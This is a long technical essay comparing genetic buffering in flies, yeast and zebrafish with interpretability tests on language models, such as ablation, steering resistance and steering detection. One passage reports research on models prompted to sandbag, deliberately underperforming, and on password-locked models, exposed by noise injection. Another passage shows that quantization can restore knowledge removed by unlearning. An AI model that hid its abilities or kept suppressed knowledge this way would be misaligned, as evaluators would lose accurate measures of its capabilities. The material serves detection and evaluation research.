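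An ablation can also fall inside a plateau, the range in which edits don't change the output. If a head's output is a tenth as long as the residual stream and at right angles to the rest of it, removing the head rotates the stream by about 6°. That might be too small a change to leave the plateau, in which case the output stays the same even if no other head takes over. To check, the researcher can amplify the change to two, four and eight times its size. A response that stays flat and then jumps suggests a plateau, whereas a small response that grows steadily suggests that the head has a weak effect.

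Researchers should also measure how far the activation moves along the direction on real text. If the plateau ends within that range, the model probably responds to the direction in normal use. If the plateau ends far outside that range, a successful steering experiment shows that the direction can change the behaviour, but not that the model ordinarily uses it. This comparison is especially useful for steering, which often needs vectors large enough to leave the plateau.

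## Switching off a suspected buffer

If one component keeps upstream edits from affecting the output, disabling it should increase their effects. Biologists have run this test on Hsp90, a protein that seemed to hide genetic differences in flies and plants. The results took almost twenty years to interpret, mainly because a protein can look like a buffer without making an organism more robust to new mutations.

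### Hsp90 in flies and plants

Hsp90 is a chaperone, a protein that helps other proteins fold and stay in shape. Many of the proteins it supports carry signals that guide development. Rutherford, Hirate and Swalla (2007) note in *The Hsp90 Capacitor, Developmental Remodeling, and Evolution* that although cells contain a lot of Hsp90, losing one of the two copies of its gene seriously impairs many of these signalling proteins. Heat can have a similar effect because it damages other proteins, which then occupy the available Hsp90.

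In 1998, Rutherford and Lindquist reported that fruit flies with one faulty copy of the gene for Hsp90 sometimes had deformed wings, eyes or legs. Drugs that inhibit Hsp90 also produced abnormalities. The kind of abnormality depended on the strain of fly, which suggested that the strains already carried different hidden variants. If the loss of Hsp90 had caused them by itself, every strain should have had the same defects.

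Breeding experiments supported this. In one, the researchers crossed a single male that had a deformed eye with related normal females and bred from the deformed offspring. In the fourth generation they split the flies into three lines bred for the deformity and three bred against it. By the fifteenth generation, 80% to 90% of the flies in the first three lines had deformed eyes, compared with almost none in the others. The Hsp90 mutation had disappeared from all six lines because flies without it reproduced better. The mutation therefore couldn't explain the difference, which had to come from inherited variants in other genes. As with Waddington's four-winged flies, selection had gathered enough of these variants to produce the trait without the original disturbance.

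Queitsch, Sangster and Lindquist extended the result to plants in 2002 by growing *Arabidopsis* seedlings with drugs that inhibit Hsp90. Again, the abnormalities differed between genetic lines. But some lines produced the same abnormalities without the drug, though less often and more mildly. *Selection Transforms the Landscape of Genetic Variation Interacting with Hsp90* (Geiler-Samerotte, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) points out that the drug may therefore have increased variation among genetically identical plants instead of exposing hidden differences between lines.

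Rutherford and colleagues use thresholds to explain why these traits appear suddenly. The strength of a developmental signal varies continuously, but an abnormality appears only if the signal is too weak or too strong. They estimate that halving Hsp90 weakens the signal behind bristle number by more than two standard deviations. If an abnormality appeared only in flies whose signal was at least three standard deviations below the original average, about 0.1% of flies would have it. If the average fell by two standard deviations, the share would rise to about 16% without any change in the flies' genes.

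The same shift moves flies away from the upper threshold, so abnormalities caused by too strong a signal become rarer. Impairing Hsp90 can therefore hide some genetic differences while revealing others.

### Objections to the buffering account

One objection is that impairing Hsp90 might create new mutations. Specchia and colleagues found in 2010 that Hsp90 helps suppress transposons, stretches of DNA that can move to new places in the genome. They traced the defect in one abnormal fly to a new transposon insertion in the gene *noc*. A later paper from the group, *The "Special" crystal-Stellate System in Drosophila melanogaster Reveals Mechanisms Underlying piRNA Pathway-Mediated Canalization*, concludes that new mutations explain Hsp90's effect on body form "at least in part".

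Siegal and Masel (2012), in *Hsp90 depletion goes wild*, reply that transposons seem to move only after a much larger loss of Hsp90 than the halving in the 1998 experiments. They also cite flies with one faulty copy of *piwi*, another gene needed to suppress transposons. In a sensitive strain, mothers with this fault had more offspring with eye outgrowths but showed no extra transposon activity. This is a good reply for flies with half the normal Hsp90, but it can't establish the cause of every abnormality in the original experiments.

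Another objection is that Hsp90 may not be special. Bergman and Siegal (2003), in *Evolutionary capacitance as a general feature of complex gene networks*, simulated networks of ten genes that regulate each other. They evolved 100 populations of 500 networks each for 400 generations, with strong selection for one pattern of gene activity. They then disabled each gene in turn in every member of each population. In 996 of 1,000 comparisons, the population varied more with the gene disabled than with it intact, although they had not designed any gene to be a buffer.

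Hsp90 is also less prominent in experiments on real organisms. Masel (2013), in *Q&A*, describes a search for fly DNA whose deletion reveals hidden variation. The search found many new sites but not Hsp90. Levy and Siegal (2008), in *Network Hubs Buffer Environmental Variation in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, looked for yeast genes that keep cell shape stable under small environmental differences. Chaperones were not overrepresented among the genes they found.

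Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues raised the most serious objection: natural selection determines which variants are left to study. Suppose half of all new mutations have visible effects only when Hsp90 works, and the other half only when it is impaired. Hsp90 then doesn't change how many new mutations have visible effects. But selection removes harmful mutations whose effects are visible, so the wild population mostly keeps the ones that Hsp90 hides. Impairing Hsp90 in that population would reveal a lot of variation and make Hsp90 look like a general buffer.

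To test whether Hsp90 buffers new mutations, Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues used 94 yeast lines descended from one ancestor. Earlier researchers had restarted each line 100 times from a randomly chosen colony, so selection had removed few of the new mutations. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues grew the lines with and without a low dose of an Hsp90 inhibitor and summarized cell shape in 29 measures. If Hsp90 buffered the mutations, the inhibitor should have made the lines differ more. Instead, the differences shrank significantly on seven measures and grew significantly on none.

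The inhibitor tended to increase the differences in four collections of yeast that had been through natural selection or brewing. It tended to reduce them in 78 new crosses between two wild strains, which had combinations of genes that selection had never acted on. This pattern fits the selection account well.

In every collection, though, most of the interaction between Hsp90 and the yeast's genes changed which lines had high or low values without changing how widely the lines were spread. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues call this "line crossing". Only a change in the spread, which they call "line spreading", is evidence of buffering.

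Selection may also explain much of Bergman and Siegal's result, since their populations had evolved towards a single outcome. It explains less of their test with environmental noise, in which they disturbed the genes' starting activity. In that test, disabling a gene increased variation in 434 of 500 comparisons even among networks that had not yet evolved.

### A panel of edits

The yeast design carries over to a language model if edits to earlier components take the place of mutations. The suspected buffer is a later component, and freezing it at its clean value takes the place of the drug:

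1. Choose a panel of upstream edits by a rule that ignores their effects, such as resample-ablating every head in layers 4 to 7.
2. Run the intact model on each prompt and save the suspected buffer's activation.
3. Make each edit with the suspected buffer free to respond, and record the change in logit difference. This is the active effect.
4. Make each edit again with the suspected buffer held at its saved value. This is the frozen effect.
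5. Compare the spread of the active effects with the spread of the frozen ones.

The spread is the square root of the average squared effect. Biologists usually measure spread around the group's average, but here it is measured from zero, which means no change from the intact run. If a buffer shrank every effect from −1.0 to −0.3, the spread around the average would be zero in both conditions and would miss the buffering.

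Each edit also gets an interaction score, which is what the suspected buffer's response added to the output:

interaction = active effect − frozen effect

In this made-up panel, a sham is a comparison component that nobody suspects of buffering:

| Edit | Active effect | Suspected buffer frozen | Interaction | Sham frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | −1.2 | +0.8 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.9 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
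| 3 | +0.3 | +0.8 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| 4 | −0.6 | −1.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| 5 | +0.1 | +0.6 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| 6 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| Spread | 0.47 | 0.87 | | 0.50 |

Freezing the suspected buffer nearly doubles the spread, while freezing the sham hardly changes it. The interactions for edits 1 to 5 have the opposite sign to the frozen effects, so the component offset both harmful and helpful edits. Edit 6 is an exception, because the component's response made the damage worse.

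The choice of edits can produce the same false impression as natural selection. Suppose freezing a component changes one edit's effect from −0.2 to −1.0 and another's from −1.0 to −0.2. The effects have the same spread in both conditions, so the component interacts with the edits but doesn't buffer them overall. A researcher who kept only edits that looked harmless in the intact model would discard the second one and conclude that the component hides 80% of the damage. In the panel above, keeping only the four edits whose effects were 0.4 or less with the component active would raise the ratio of the two spreads from 1.9 to 3.3.

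Freezing a suspected buffer has an advantage over using an Hsp90 inhibitor, which affects every cell, including those with no mutations. In an unedited run, freezing changes nothing because the saved value is what the component would have written anyway. Ablating the suspected buffer and then repeating the panel would be more like using the drug. But ablation also removes the component's normal contribution, which could move the model to a steeper part of its response curve. Every edit might then have a larger effect even if the component had never responded to any of them.

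### Controls for the panel

A sham is necessary because disabling an important part may increase variation whatever its function. In data from yeast deletion strains, Bergman and Siegal found that slower-growing strains tended to have more variable gene activity, though the correlation was only about −0.2. *A Gene's Ability to Buffer Variation Is Predicted by Its Fitness Contribution* reports a similar link in its title. Ablating the sham from the intact model should therefore do about as much damage as ablating the suspected buffer. The sham should also come from a similar layer, and its activation should change by a similar amount across the panel. Freezing a component that never reacts to the edits would have no effect, so such a component would be too easy a comparison.

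Measurement error can also look like spread. An edit with no true effect will have a measured effect slightly above or below zero, and squaring makes either one positive. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues dealt with this by separating variation within a yeast strain from variation between strains. For a model, the researcher can split the prompts in half, measure each edit's effect in both halves, and multiply the two results instead of squaring one. If an edit with no true effect scores +0.3 in one half and −0.2 in the other, the product is −0.06. Over many such edits, the products average about zero.

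A researcher who freezes hundreds of components and picks the strongest result needs to repeat the measurement on held-out prompts, and preferably also on new edits.

The yeast study also repeated its test with a second Hsp90 inhibitor of unrelated structure. The lines responded to the two drugs in nearly the same way. The median correlation between these responses was 0.95, compared with 0.76 between responses to the first drug and to a shorter growing time. A comparable check in a model is to hold the suspected buffer at its average over many unedited prompts instead of its clean value on the current prompt. Another is to hold it halfway between its clean value and the value it would take in response to the edit. If the buffer's response causes the buffering, the edit's effect should then usually fall between its effects with the buffer active and with it frozen.

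Several results would count against buffering:

| Result of freezing | More likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The spread falls | The component passes on or amplifies the edits |
| Individual effects change but the spread does not | The component interacts with the edits without buffering them overall |
| Freezing the sham increases the spread as much | The model is sensitive to holding any such component fixed |
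| The spread rises only for edits chosen for their small effects | The choice of edits produced the result |
| The increase disappears on held-out prompts | The component was selected by chance |

If one edit accounts for the whole increase in spread, the component may compensate for that edit but is not a general buffer. An unchanged spread does not rule out buffering, because other components may compensate while this one is frozen, as the copy-suppression heads seem to have done in Pythia-1B.

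Researchers have already used parts of this design on language models. Gong and colleagues froze backup heads after removing the name movers and compared them with random heads. In a study of resistance to steering, researchers ablated latents linked to self-correction. The complete test is a proposal that combines a panel of edits chosen without regard to their effect, a comparison of spreads, and a sham matched for damage. L10H7 in GPT-2 small would be a practical first case because it has a known mechanism for opposing earlier heads.

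### Noise that improves performance

A cruder test is to disturb the whole model and see whether hidden differences appear. Two models may get the same score on a set of questions even though one cannot answer them and the other can but deliberately answers badly (sandbagging). Adding random noise normally makes a model worse, but in the second model it may disrupt the sandbagging before it destroys the ability to answer, which would raise the score.

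*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) tested this by adding random noise to the weights of models prompted to underperform. The researchers tried noise levels from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, with five random draws, and consistently found levels that improved the sandbagging models' performance. With so many noisy runs, the best would sometimes beat the original score by luck, so they also tested the models without the instruction to underperform. Depending on the model, between 61% and 100% of single draws produced a larger improvement under sandbagging than any draw did without it.

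The test also worked on two password-locked models, which perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Noise improved their scores when the password was absent but never when it was present. The researchers found no consistent pattern across models or tests that would predict how much noise to use, so each case needs its own range of levels.

Noise can raise a model's score without revealing hidden knowledge. A model that chooses wrong answers on purpose can score below chance on a multiple-choice test, and noise that only scrambles its answers would raise the score towards chance. A score well above chance is much stronger evidence of hidden knowledge, because random noise contains no information about the right answers. The ability must already have been in the weights, much as the differences between fly strains pointed to variants that were already there. But the noise affects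 every component at once, so the result doesn't identify the part that was holding performance down.

### Quantization and unlearning

Rounding a model's weights can also reveal knowledge that developers thought they had removed through unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget particular material. Quantization rounds weights to lower precision to save memory, and 4-bit quantization allows only 16 levels for each weight within a block. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), a model trained to forget a set of books retained 13% of its original knowledge of them at full precision and about 89% after quantization.

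The usual explanation is that unlearning changes the weights too little. Developers keep the changes small to protect the model's other abilities, and rounding then often gives a changed weight the same value as the original. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) estimates that unlearning changes each weight in Llama 3.1 8B by around 0.000001, while the gap between rounding levels is about 0.00084. If weights are spread evenly between levels, only about one in 840 would round differently after unlearning.

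Quantizing an unlearned model differs from switching off a buffer, because it may undo most of the unlearning edit and return the model close to its original state. The result still shows that testing behaviour at full precision can't distinguish a model that has lost the knowledge from one in which small weight changes suppress it.

Recent work confirms the problem but finds that its size varies:

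- *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that models trained to forget news articles retained about 13% of the original knowledge on average, and about 54% after 4-bit quantization.
- *Forgetting That Sticks* tested six methods for removing hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3.1 8B. Quantization brought some of it back with every gradient-based method, but the recovery gaps were only 0.06 to 0.07. These gaps are on a different scale from the percentages above, so they don't necessarily mean that a smaller share of the knowledge returned.

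The news study also offers another explanation, sharpness, in which the forgetting holds only very close to the trained weights, so a disturbance as small as rounding can undo it. Researchers could compare the explanations by adding random noise of the same size as the rounding error to an unlearned model. If sharpness is enough to explain the recovery, the noise should restore about as much knowledge as quantization does. If quantization works by returning weights to their original values, it should restore much more than the noise does.

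*QUAIL* (2026) adds a penalty during unlearning to try to stop quantization from restoring the forgotten knowledge. The penalty applies unless the model's logits differ from the original model's by a set margin, which pushes weight changes past the rounding boundaries. This could make the forgetting survive quantization, but it wouldn't show that the knowledge is gone, because noise, further training or a different prompt might still bring it back.

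## Testing whether a model resisted steering

A steering vector sometimes has little effect on what a model writes. Researchers may then say that the model resisted, but there are three possible reasons for the failure:

- Later layers did not read the direction. The vector stayed in the residual stream, but no later component responded to it in a way that mattered.
- Later layers cancelled the change by writing against it within the same forward pass.
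- The model overrode it over later tokens. The vector changed the start of the answer, and the model then returned to the original task.

Only cancelling and overriding are forms of compensation.

The vector itself may also be poor. Researchers usually build one by averaging the difference in activation between pairs of examples, and if these differences point in conflicting directions, they largely cancel out. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that individual differences were about equally long for every behaviour tested, but the averaged vectors varied widely in length because the differences were better aligned for some behaviours than for others. Researchers should therefore check how well the differences align before looking for resistance.

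### Vectors far larger than natural changes

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), Shih, Winnicki and Darve tested whether successful steering recreates an activation that the model would normally have. Their prompts contained ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, followed by a new word. They also made shuffled prompts by swapping answers among the examples, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then tried to restore the right answer on the shuffled prompts with function vectors, which combine the outputs of attention heads that carry information about the task.

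For reference, they copied the final token's activations from the correct prompt into the shuffled run at the steering layer and every later layer. This produced the right answer on all 64 test prompts in each model. The table gives the effect of each other edit as a share of the reference gain, measured by how much the model favoured the right answer over a wrong one:

| Edit at one layer | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish |
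|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |
| Steering vector shrunk to natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Activation copied from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Natural difference, enlarged to the steering vector's length | 61% | −10% |
| Another task's vector, same length | 67% | −3% |
| Random direction, same length | 18% | −32% |

"Natural size" is the distance between the model's own activations on the correct and shuffled prompts. The effective steering vectors were 77 times the median natural size in Qwen (a length of 210.8 versus 2.74) and 26 times in Llama (20.2 versus 0.78).

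Given these results, the failure of a natural-sized edit is weak evidence that the model resisted it. Shih and colleagues found that inserting even the exact activation from the correct prompt at a single layer had almost no effect. The final token's activation may not have contained much information about the task at that layer, and later layers could still use information from the shuffled examples at other positions. The edit may also have been too small to move the activation off a plateau.

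Successful steering needs equally careful interpretation. In Qwen, another task's vector worked slightly better than the past-tense vector, so the past-tense vector's success is weak evidence of how the model represents tense. In Llama, only the past-tense vector worked, which is better evidence that its direction matters. But it worked only at a size far outside the natural range, so the result does not show that the model normally uses that direction at that layer. Shih and colleagues chose one task, layer and strength per model because steering worked well there, so the results of 77 and 26 may not be typical.

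They also made an edit that later layers did use. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. Part of the state is a bit that depends on the order of the moves. When they changed the activation that stored this bit but not the written text, the model calculated the next state from the new value on 80% of test items in one version of the task and 91% in another. Random edits of the same kind had this effect on about 2% of items.

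The result also changed correctly when Shih and colleagues changed the next move, whereas a push towards one answer would have produced that answer whatever the move was. This kind of test gives stronger evidence than a high success rate. A function vector reached 64% on the first version of the task, but at most about 13% of its squared length lay in the directions the other edit used.

### Removing the vector at a later layer

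Shih and colleagues also tested how far into the network the effect continues to depend on the vector itself. They added the vector at the usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place what the layers in between had computed. For all 14 vectors, much of the task-specific effect survived only when they subtracted the vector late in the network. The earliest layers where this happened ranged from block 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen and from block 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama.

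The early layers therefore had not turned the vector into a representation of the task that could work without it. If the network cancels the vector halfway through, the result could be the same as subtracting it, so steering can fail even if many layers respond to the vector at first. When steering succeeds, enough of the vector presumably survives through most of the network's layers.

Subtracting the full vector at a later layer assumes that all of it is still there. Suppose a researcher adds a vector of length 10 and the layers in between cancel 4. Subtracting 10 then leaves −4, an edit in the opposite direction, which could itself remove the effect. It is safer to measure how much of the vector remains at that layer and subtract only that amount.

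Adding the vector after the last block tests whether its effect depends on later layers. This produced −3% of the reference gain in Qwen and 6% in Llama, which suggests that the early vector works through later computation rather than by directly raising the right word's score. Shih and colleagues treat this result as supplementary because another control in the same experiment narrowly missed a numerical tolerance.

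### Following the change through the layers

To test for cancellation more directly, researchers can run the same text with and without steering and subtract one residual stream from the other at each layer. The remaining change has a total length and a projection, which is the amount that lies along the added direction. In this made-up example, the researcher adds a vector of length 4:

| What later layers did | Along the added direction | In other directions | Total length | Cosine similarity to the added direction |
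|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left it unread | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| Cancelled it | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.93 |
| Converted it into something else | 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.08 |
| Responded but left it in place | 4.0 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 0.55 |

Cosine similarity alone would be misleading here because it stays high after cancellation and falls after conversion. The projection falls by the same amount in both cases, so telling them apart requires the total length.

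In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added concept vectors to the tokens of a sentence in Llama-3.1-8B and tracked them through later layers. The residual stream's projection onto the concept vector decayed roughly exponentially, and the steered stream became more similar to the unsteered one. The similarity could have increased simply because the stream grows in magnitude, so the falling projection is better evidence of cancellation.

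The vector could still affect the output after most of it had faded. When Hahami and colleagues edited one of ten sentences at an early layer, the model could identify the edited sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. In a version with five sentences, every head in the next layer increased its attention to the edited sentence more than to any other. Information about the edit had therefore reached other positions before the change faded, and a researcher who tracked only the edited tokens would miss it.

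Conversion also happens in practice. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained steering vectors one layer at a time, and these improved mathematical reasoning. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the change caused by an early vector stayed fairly consistent across tokens as it passed through the network, but it became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained at later layers. Someone who looked only for a later layer's own steering vector would conclude that the change had disappeared, even though it still improved accuracy.

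The opposite mistake is to treat the presence of the added vector as the model's response. *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals* (2026) attributes all of the rise in similarity at the steering layer to the addition of the vector, and all of the rise five layers later to further computation. Its method uses learned connections between layers, so these proportions may not apply to an ordinary transformer. The distinction still applies, so researchers should subtract the added vector before measuring a response.

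Steering at several layers may help if later layers cancel a single edit, and *CircuitSteer* (2026) gives this as a reason for its multi-layer method. But success with multi-layer steering does not prove that cancellation was the problem, because the total edit is also larger. A fairer comparison would use single-layer and multi-layer edits of the same total size.

### Early correction in a diffusion language model

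Diffusion language models start with an answer made entirely of mask tokens and replace them with words over many steps. In *Subliminal Clocks*, Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) studied how two of these models, LLaDA and Dream, represent the share of the answer already filled in. They trained a probe at each layer to estimate this share from a single token's activation. To steer the models, they subtracted the average activation for the current stage and added the average for a different stage.

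At layer 29, a late layer of LLaDA, steering the activation towards a later stage made the model more confident in its predictions. Random changes of the same size had no consistent effect on confidence and changed the predictions about half as much overall. At early layers, the steering vectors usually had no more effect than random ones.

Rulli and colleagues then steered LLaDA at layer 6 and compared the probe estimates at each later layer with those from an unsteered run. The gap shrank with depth and had nearly disappeared by the final blocks for most targets. It lasted longer when they steered towards a finished answer, particularly during the first few steps, when most of the answer was still masked.

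This is good evidence of correction within the forward pass, because steering the same signal later in the network had clear effects. Using a separate probe at each layer also avoids relying on one fixed direction. But the probes cannot show how the correction works. Later layers might respond to the edit and cancel it, as neighbouring layers often do in ordinary language models, or they might recalculate the share from the mask tokens, which steering does not change. The probes were also less accurate in the deepest layers, which may partly explain why the gap shrinks there.

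### Recovery in the middle of an answer

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper et al., 2026) studies answers in which steering works at first. The model starts writing about the wrong topic, then writes something like "wait, that's not right" and returns to the question, even though the researchers are still adding the steering vector at every token.

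McKenzie and colleagues asked five models 38 practical questions, such as how to organize a closet, and steered each answer towards an unrelated topic. The steering directions came from latents, the individual features of a sparse autoencoder. For each latent, the researchers adjusted the steering strength until first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each answer wherever the steered model explicitly started again and scored every attempt. The researchers counted an answer as resistance if it contained a restart and the last attempt scored higher than the first.

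Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and met the full definition in 3.8%. The rate was below 1% in the smaller models (Llama-3.1-8B and three versions of Gemma 2). None of 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart, so steering caused the behaviour. Vectors made from random Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate of 3.6% in Llama-3.3-70B, which means the behaviour does not depend on sparse autoencoders.

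The measure misses any answer that drifts back to the question without an explicit restart, so smaller models may recover more often than their low rates suggest. McKenzie and colleagues tried a broader judge that also looked for gradual recovery, but it was unreliable. Answers it rated at least 8 out of 10 received an average of 3.3 from a human. They also steered Llama-3.3-70B at a layer chosen partly because recovery was clearer there, so its 3.8% rate may be higher than at other layers.

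Recovery was most common at intermediate steering strengths. In a separate test of ten strengths, successful restarts peaked at 1.0% of answers, at a strength just below the one used in the main experiment. Weaker steering leaves little to correct, while stronger steering makes the text repetitive or incoherent. The position of the peak is uncertain because 1.0% of about 226 answers is only two or three.

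McKenzie and colleagues also identified 26 latents whose activity differed between answers that matched their question and answers taken from other questions. Ablating these latents by setting them to zero during steering reduced restarts by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5% of answers. Ablating random latents with similar activity did not reduce restarts. On 20 new questions, ablating all 26 latents lowered the rate of successful restarts from 5.0% to 3.8%, a difference of only three answers out of about 240 in each condition.

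The main ablation is good evidence that these latents contribute to restarts, although about half of them were no more active on off-topic text than on relevant text. It does not show how much they contribute, because other latents may have produced the remaining restarts all along or may have compensated for the ablation.

### Reacting to off-topic text

A model could restart its answer because it reads its own off-topic text, without detecting the steering vector. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers and had the unsteered model continue them. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the excerpt, and about 95% of these restarts improved the answer. When steering stayed on throughout, the model restarted in 2% to 3% of answers to the same questions, and about half of those restarts improved the answer.

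Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering makes recovery less successful. The difference in frequency is harder to interpret because the test excluded cases where the steered model had corrected itself early. It used only questions on which steering had produced long off-topic passages.

Another control tested whether the model then stays on topic simply because its recent text is on topic. McKenzie and colleagues used 447 recoveries and scored three kinds of text that the model produced under steering:

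| Steered text | Average relevance score |
|---|---|
| No earlier text to continue | 8.7 |
| Continuing an on-topic passage of matched length | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its restart | 54.5 |

The on-topic passage accounts for about 47% of the improvement from 8.7 to 54.5. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the model's own correction may be more helpful context than an ordinary passage, or that self-correction may activate other mechanisms that oppose the steering vector.

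Selection could also explain part of the remaining gap. The recoveries were in the sample because the second attempt had improved, but the continuations of the on-topic passage were not selected for success. A fairer test would generate several new continuations under steering from the point just after each restart and score all of them.

Checking whether steering still acts on later tokens requires keeping the text fixed. *VERS* (2026) does this for a method that adds vectors only at paragraph breaks, about 36 times per answer. It runs each finished answer through the model twice, with and without the vectors. The probabilities of tokens immediately after a break changed by a median factor of 793. Those of other tokens, which the vectors could influence only through stored activations from earlier positions, changed very little.

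With this kind of steering, researchers intervene only at paragraph breaks, so a return to normal between them is not resistance. The effect at the breaks also did not fade over long answers. McKenzie and colleagues, by contrast, added the vector at every generated token.

### Detecting a steering vector

A model that can detect steering does not necessarily resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report when someone had added a concept vector and to name the concept. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts not in the training data, with no false alarms. Before this training, the seven models detected between 0% and 8%.

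The trained models were easier to steer. Fonseca Rivera and Africa used vectors to push five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and the success rate was higher after training in all five. In Qwen 2.5 32B, it rose from 21.2% to 34.8%. At the highest steering strength, 55% of that model's answers before training were incoherent, while the trained models still wrote fluently and often gave the intended wrong answer. Some of the apparent resistance before training was therefore incoherent output.

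Models can sometimes detect steering without training for that purpose, but the evidence is mixed:

- *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found moderate detection with no false alarms in Gemma3-27B after its usual post-training. Before post-training, the model reported a vector about 40% of the time whether or not there was one.
- *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B could detect an earlier vector. The researchers generated no text while steering was on, so the model could not have relied on strange wording in its own answer.
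- Hahami and colleagues found that yes-or-no detection in Llama-3.1-8B came entirely from a general shift towards "yes". The strongest vectors raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 when the question was about detection, and by 3.22 when it was about something plainly false, such as whether humans can breathe underwater.

Even real detection may be crude. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models can notice that something is unusual without being able to identify the concept. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises the possibility that they only respond to an irregularity and do not represent their own internal state. It also notes that fine-tuning can create a new detection mechanism, so results from fine-tuned models do not show that ordinary models have one.

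*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces Gemma3-27B's detection of steering vectors to features that respond to many vectors and suppress later features that would otherwise produce "no". This explains how the model can report a vector, but not how it could oppose the vector's effect on the rest of its answer. None of these studies shows a model without special training using detection to resist steering.

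### A protocol for a suspected case of resistance

A complete test combines measurements across strengths, layers and tokens:

1. Measure how far the activation naturally moves between prompts with and without the target behaviour. Test strengths from that size up to the point where the text becomes incoherent.
2. At each strength, run several random directions of the same length, a vector for an unrelated behaviour, and an unsteered control. Score the target behaviour, the original task and coherence separately.
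3. Keep the text fixed and measure the change in the stream at every later layer, both at the edited tokens and at those after them. Record its total length and its projection onto the added direction. If possible, also use a probe trained separately at each layer.
4. Score the generated answer from start to finish to find where it moves towards the steered behaviour and where it returns to the task.
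5. Run the finished answer through the model again with and without the vector. Compare each token's logits, including those of words related to the steered topic.
6. If the answer recovers, have the unsteered model continue the same off-topic text. Also generate new steered continuations from just after the restart.

The random directions are needed for the measurements inside the network as well as for the final behaviour. If later layers shrink every direction by the same proportion, they are not responding specifically to the steering vector. The results can then distinguish the main explanations:

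| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The change stays in the stream, but affects the output no more than random directions do | Later layers do not read the direction at that strength |
| Both the projection and the total length shrink, and little of the change reaches other positions | Later layers cancel the change |
| The projection shrinks, but the total length does not | Later layers convert the change into another form |
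| The answer recovers, but the vector still shifts the logits as strongly as before | The text already written outweighs the steering |
| The answer recovers, and the vector now shifts the logits less | The new context may reduce the model's response to the vector, so the layer measurements should be compared before and after recovery |
| The target behaviour is rare because the text is incoherent | Steering has damaged the model's ability to write |

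## Comparing momentary edits with lasting ones

Ablation in a language model usually lasts for only one run. Biologists can make either temporary or permanent edits, and the two often give different results. In zebrafish, temporarily blocking a gene's product has often caused defects that do not appear when the gene is deleted or disabled.

### Blocking a gene's product and disabling the gene

Researchers can inject embryos with a morpholino, a short synthetic molecule that binds to a gene's messenger RNA (mRNA) and stops the cell from making protein from it. Biologists call this a knockdown, whereas a knockout changes the gene itself.

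*Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns* (Rossi, Kontarakis et al., 2015) compared knocking down *egfl7*, a gene involved in forming blood vessels, with mutating it. Fish embryos injected with a morpholino to knock down the gene had severe vascular defects. Fish with a severe mutation in the gene looked normal, apart from brain haemorrhages in fewer than 5%, and grew into fertile adults.

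The morpholino might have harmed the embryos in some other way. To check, Rossi and colleagues injected the offspring of parents that each had one mutant copy of *egfl7*. About a quarter of these offspring have two mutant copies, which leaves the morpholino almost nothing to block, so any defects in them would be side effects. At a low dose, only one of the 42 examined embryos with vascular defects had two mutant copies, compared with about ten expected by chance. Of ten embryos that looked normal, eight had two mutant copies. The defects therefore came mostly from losing the gene's product.

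The mutants had compensated for the loss of Egfl7. Among more than 6,000 proteins, only Emilin3a differed significantly between mutant and normal embryos, with over five times as much in the mutants. Emilins share an important region with Egfl7, and injecting emilin mRNA prevented the defects in many of the morpholino-treated embryos.

El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019) found in *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation* that the response begins when cells break down the faulty mRNA that many mutant genes produce. This breakdown increases the activity of genes with similar sequences. Supplying normal *egfl7* mRNA did not reduce the response, so the missing protein was not the trigger. For two other genes, injecting quickly degraded copies of the RNA into normal embryos was enough to activate related genes, even though nothing was missing. The yeast cells differ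 because they respond to a shortage, making more of a duplicate enzyme when they lack lysine.

This mechanism predicts that a deletion that leaves no mRNA should cause more harm than a mutation that leaves faulty mRNA. For *egfl7*, it did:

| Edit | Blood vessels | Emilin genes |
|---|---|---|
| Morpholino blocks protein production | Severe defects | No increase |
| A second knockdown method reduces the mRNA by about 60% | Defects of varying severity | No increase |
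| Mutation leaves faulty mRNA | Nearly normal | Clear increase |
| Deletion of the whole gene leaves no mRNA | Pronounced defects | Smaller increase |

### Side effects of the blocking reagent

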